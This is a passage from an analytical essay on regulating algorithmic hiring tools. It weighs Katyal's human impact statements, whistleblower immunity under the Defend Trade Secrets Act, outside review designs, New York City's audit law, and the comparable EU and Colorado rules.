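According to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026), the DOJ's opinion would require plaintiffs to offer robust proof of causation and identify an "equally effective" alternative, while making business necessity easier for employers to show. In the worked example, the employer would reply that 334 qualified candidates are fewer than 340. The plaintiff would answer that the difference may be chance, and the entry on statistical error would become the most important part of the statement. A stricter test may also make it harder for an employer to correct its own model under *Ricci*, because the employer would have less reason to expect to lose a disparate impact suit.

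The opinion does not change Title VII. Private claims and claims under state law survive, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Employers therefore still have a legal reason to look for disparities, but less reason to expect a federal agency to pursue them.

They may also have less data. Since 1966 the commission has required companies with at least 100 employees to report their workforces' demographic make-up each year. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 in July 2026 to propose ending this requirement. The reports cover employees rather than applicants, so a company following Katyal's first criterion would have to gather more data anyway. But the commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the requirement "may encourage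 employers to engage in discrimination" by prompting them to diversify their workforces unlawfully. An employer that recorded its applicants' race for a human impact statement could expect the same objection.

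## Who checks a company that assesses itself

Katyal ends her discussion of impact statements by cautioning that a comprehensive one may cost too much or take too long. Environmental impact statements, her main model, can take months or even years to revise, and a company could retrain a hiring filter several times in that period.

Katyal takes her more serious doubt from Osagie Obasogie, who wrote in 2012 about race impact assessments in the regulation of genetics. Obasogie warned that without a commitment to a set of norms, an assessment can become "a mere procedural tool", open to interests that work against its purpose. The people who write a statement about a hiring filter work for the company that wants to use it. They decide which groups to count, which alternatives to test and how to describe the results. The outcome can be biased even if nobody lies. For example, a team with a launch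 date could give up on alternatives after the first one performed badly and still report truthfully on everything it had tried.

Katyal does not say whether the company has to publish its statement. She writes that it would assure the public of a commitment to fairness, which suggests that at least part of it would be public, but a company could publish the commitment and keep the figures to itself. She wants enough detail for "reviewers" to compare the alternatives, but doesn't say who the reviewers are or who employs them. She also doesn't say what should happen if a company writes a bad statement or fails to write one.

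Katyal reports that the AI Now Institute found similar gaps in the European model. It complained that organisations need not publish their data protection impact assessments, and that the process includes neither review by outside researchers nor a chance for the public to comment. She replies that most of these criticisms concern public agencies, and that the process can still help shape what people expect of companies. But the European process, as she describes it, requires an organisation whose assessment shows a high risk to take it to the data protection authority, and the British authority promises advice within three months. Her own design doesn't involve a regulator, so the company's staff may be the only people who ever read the statement.

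### Protection for whistleblowers

To guard against self-interest inside the company, Katyal turns to employees who report what they see. She relies on the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal law that mainly gives companies stronger remedies against people who take their secrets. The Act also contains an exception. An employee is immune from liability under federal and state trade secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, for the sole purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law. The immunity extends to documents filed under seal in court. (One passage Katyal quotes describes this as "criminal and civil liability", where it should say immunity.)

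An engineer who worried about a hiring filter could therefore take the code and the test results to a lawyer, who would work out whether the company had broken the law. Katyal likes this approach because the information stays confidential, so an innocent company loses little, and because the engineer understands the system better than an outside auditor would. She also argues that the phrase "violation of law" is broad enough to include the federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices and several privacy statutes.

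Katyal supports her case with figures on fraud from a newspaper article. She writes that nearly 40 percent of initial detections came from employee tips, compared with 16.5 percent from internal audits and 13.4 percent from management review. The same percentages appear in a 2016 study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, but the 40 percent in that study covers tips from everyone, including customers and suppliers, and employees supplied only about half of them. That would still put employees slightly ahead of internal auditors. A bigger difficulty is that disparate impact is harder to recognise than fraud such as a false invoice, because an engineer will not see a disparity unless somebody has compared the groups.

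The immunity requires a suspected violation of the law, so it is least useful where Katyal thinks the law is weakest. She argues earlier in the article that existing law misses much of the harm that algorithms do, and she concedes that it is often hard to know whether something is unlawful. It helps that the employee only has to suspect a violation, not be right about it. In the worked example, an engineer who saw group B advance at 0.6 times the rate of group A would have good reason to suspect a breach of Title VII. But an American Express employee who objected to cutting people's credit because of where they shopped would have had trouble naming a law that the company was breaking.

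Katyal answers that the Act can work even if no one uses it. A company that knows an engineer might go to a lawyer has a reason to look for disparities first, even when "the precise legal violation may not be clear". This is plausible, but she gives no evidence of it from companies that build algorithms, and the threat could also make them more secretive. She acknowledges that they might limit access to their most loyal employees. They might also avoid testing for disparities, since nobody can disclose a result that does not exist. A duty to write an impact statement would make testing harder to avoid, so her two tools may work better together. A lawyer would also learn more from a draft statement than from source code, which reveals little until someone runs data through it.

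The immunity protects an employee from a trade secret claim, but it does not stop the company from firing her, whereas many of the other whistleblower laws Katyal describes provide reinstatement and damages. The Act also offers no reward. Katyal summarises surveys of some 2,000 employees by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel, who found that rewards could be unnecessary or even counterproductive when people had a strong ethical reason to report, but mattered more when the misconduct seemed minor. An engineer who finds an unintended statistical disparity may well think it minor, so a reward could matter more in her case.

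The Act does not cover disclosures to journalists, academics, watchdog groups or the public either. Katyal's most prominent whistleblower, Christopher Wylie, made such a disclosure when he told the *Guardian* how Cambridge Analytica had harvested around 50 million Facebook profiles. Some of her other examples better support the case for outside checks. Rigged traffic lights in Italy were discovered because officials noticed an unusual number of tickets, and a breathalyser company in New Jersey disclosed its code only after a court ordered it to.

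### Katyal's later views

In early 2021 Katyal discussed the article with John Etchemendy in an interview for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). Etchemendy calls the article "forthcoming", although it had appeared in 2019. The interview's date is clear from its discussion of January 6 and of a Biden administration still "getting up and running".

Katyal speaks there of "requiring companies to do detailed impact statements", stronger language than she used in the article, but does not say who would impose the requirement. She also calls it "a really open question" how far anyone should expect companies to regulate themselves. She says her doubts began before 2019. She was optimistic when she started the article in 2015 or 2016, but became doubtful after the 2016 election, as it emerged how badly companies had underestimated disinformation. Her view of government regulation remained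 mixed. She says regulators should push the industry to do better, but on hate speech she hopes for stricter rules from the companies, "not necessarily regulation from government".

Katyal's 2022 essay *Democracy & Distrust* gives outsiders a larger role. She builds on John Hart Ely, a constitutional scholar who argued that judges should step in when the political process fails to recognise the interests of minorities. Katyal sees a similar failure in AI systems whose training data leaves minorities out. She wants a form of judicial review for such systems. Where a lawsuit is too difficult because there is little regulation to sue under, she proposes that "independent, quasi-judicial bodies" review them instead.

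A case from Houston shows what such review can achieve. The city's school district used a private company's secret algorithm to assess teachers, and twelve lost their jobs with little explanation. Experts who saw the source code concluded that teachers could not "meaningfully verify" their scores. The court agreed that this raised a due process problem, and the case settled a few months later. The teachers could make this argument because they worked for a public body. A quasi-judicial body might give private employees and job applicants a similar way to challenge decisions.

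This would improve on the 2019 design, in which the company reviews itself. But Katyal does not say who would appoint these bodies, whether they could demand documents, or whether they could stop a company from using an algorithm. She asks for oversight distinct from "the AI systems themselves", which does not require independence from the company. Her example is again the GDPR's controller, which she compares to a judge even though it is not an outsider.

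### Designs with more outside scrutiny

Katyal cites a framework for public agencies that the AI Now Institute published in 2018. Under this framework an agency assesses its own system, as a company would under Katyal's proposal, but it also lets outside researchers examine the system, publishes the assessment and invites public comment. People who think the assessment is inadequate can challenge it. The agency therefore writes its first draft knowing that other people will read it.

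It is harder to ask companies to be this open. Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), points out that people do not expect the same openness from business as from government, and that companies have trade secrets to protect. If a company has to publish everything, it may write vaguely to keep information from its competitors and critics. If it reports privately to a regulator, it may be franker, but without public scrutiny the regulator can grow too close to the industry. Selbst suggests regulators could publish reports on what they learn from many companies without publishing each assessment.

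Selbst thinks any law requiring impact assessments needs the cooperation of the companies it regulates, because they have the information and expertise that an assessment depends on. A regulator can punish a company for not filing an assessment, but it will struggle to tell whether the company thought seriously about the alternatives. This dependence also lets companies steer the process towards avoiding liability and protecting profits, a problem close to Edelman's worry about symbolic compliance. Selbst therefore expects assessments to do little to improve design, except in companies that already feel an obligation to do better.

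He is more hopeful about the documents. Even if many companies comply only partly, regulators could learn which design choices tend to cause harm and write better rules later. The records would also help in court. Someone suing over a hiring filter needs to know what the employer was trying to predict, what data it used and which alternatives it rejected, but employers currently have no regulatory incentive to write this down. Katyal's fourth, fifth and sixth criteria would produce much of that record.

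Selbst's article also contains a partial answer to Katyal's worry about cost. Under federal environmental law, a project that follows accepted practices can often qualify for a short assessment instead of a full one. A law on algorithms could likewise allow a short assessment for companies that use methods regulators have already judged adequate.

He cites Katyal's article both on trade secrecy and as an existing proposal for assessments. He also lists it among the proposals that include input from affected communities but do not explain in much detail how to get it. That reading is generous, since none of her six criteria requires the company to consult anyone. Consultation would be difficult anyway, because community groups often lack the money and technical knowledge to take part, and it is rarely obvious who should speak for the people a hiring filter might reject.

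*Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 report by Emanuel Moss and colleagues, compares impact assessments from several fields and concludes that a robust one needs, among other components, a forum that can question the organisation, judge its answers and impose consequences. Katyal's 2019 statement has no forum, but the quasi-judicial bodies in her later essay could serve as one if they had these powers. A forum would also need to review a system again after launch. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* explains that an assessment before launch relies on existing information, such as earlier uses and test results, while one after launch can examine the system's actual effects.

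Margot Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, has a more basic objection. In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), she argues that treating harm as a risk to manage tends to produce rules for fixing a technology, when sometimes nobody should use it at all. She adds that this approach handles hard-to-measure harms badly, can disguise political choices as technical ones, and usually does nothing to compensate the people harmed. A satirical paper that Selbst describes illustrates the first point. Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin invented an algorithm for choosing which elderly people to turn into food, and showed that it could pass checks for fairness, accountability and transparency.

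Kaminski's criticism applies to Katyal's impact statement, which leaves out the option of using no algorithm. It also applies to how the statement would treat someone like Kyle Behm. A good statement might have led the company to drop the personality test before he applied, but it would have given him no remedy afterwards.

### What happened when the law required an audit

New York City requires outside review of certain automated hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, an employer may not use these tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, much as the worked example does. The law does not set a ratio at which the employer must stop using the tool.

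| | Who assesses | Who sees the result | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katyal's human impact statement | The company | Not specified | No procedure |
| GDPR assessment | The organisation | The regulator, if the risk is high | The regulator |
| AI Now Institute's framework | The agency, with review by outside researchers | The public | The public and people affected |
| New York City's law | An independent auditor | The public, in summary | Anyone, by complaining to the city |

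The law fills most of the gaps in Katyal's design on paper, but few employers published anything. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices. The rest did not necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that replace or substantially assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. So an outsider cannot tell an employer that uses no such tool from one that has ignored the law.

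In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints, although rejected applicants seldom know that software has assessed them. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

An independent auditor does not fully solve the problem either. Selbst warns that professional assessors are likely to depend on the industry for their income and to want a reputation for being easy to work with. New York employers choose and pay their own auditors.

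The European Union's AI Act requires some organizations to assess how high-risk AI systems affect fundamental rights. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, but not ordinary private employers that use AI to filter job applicants. It was due to apply from August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

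Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would require many companies using AI in important decisions, including hiring, to conduct impact assessments. In August 2025, the state postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026.
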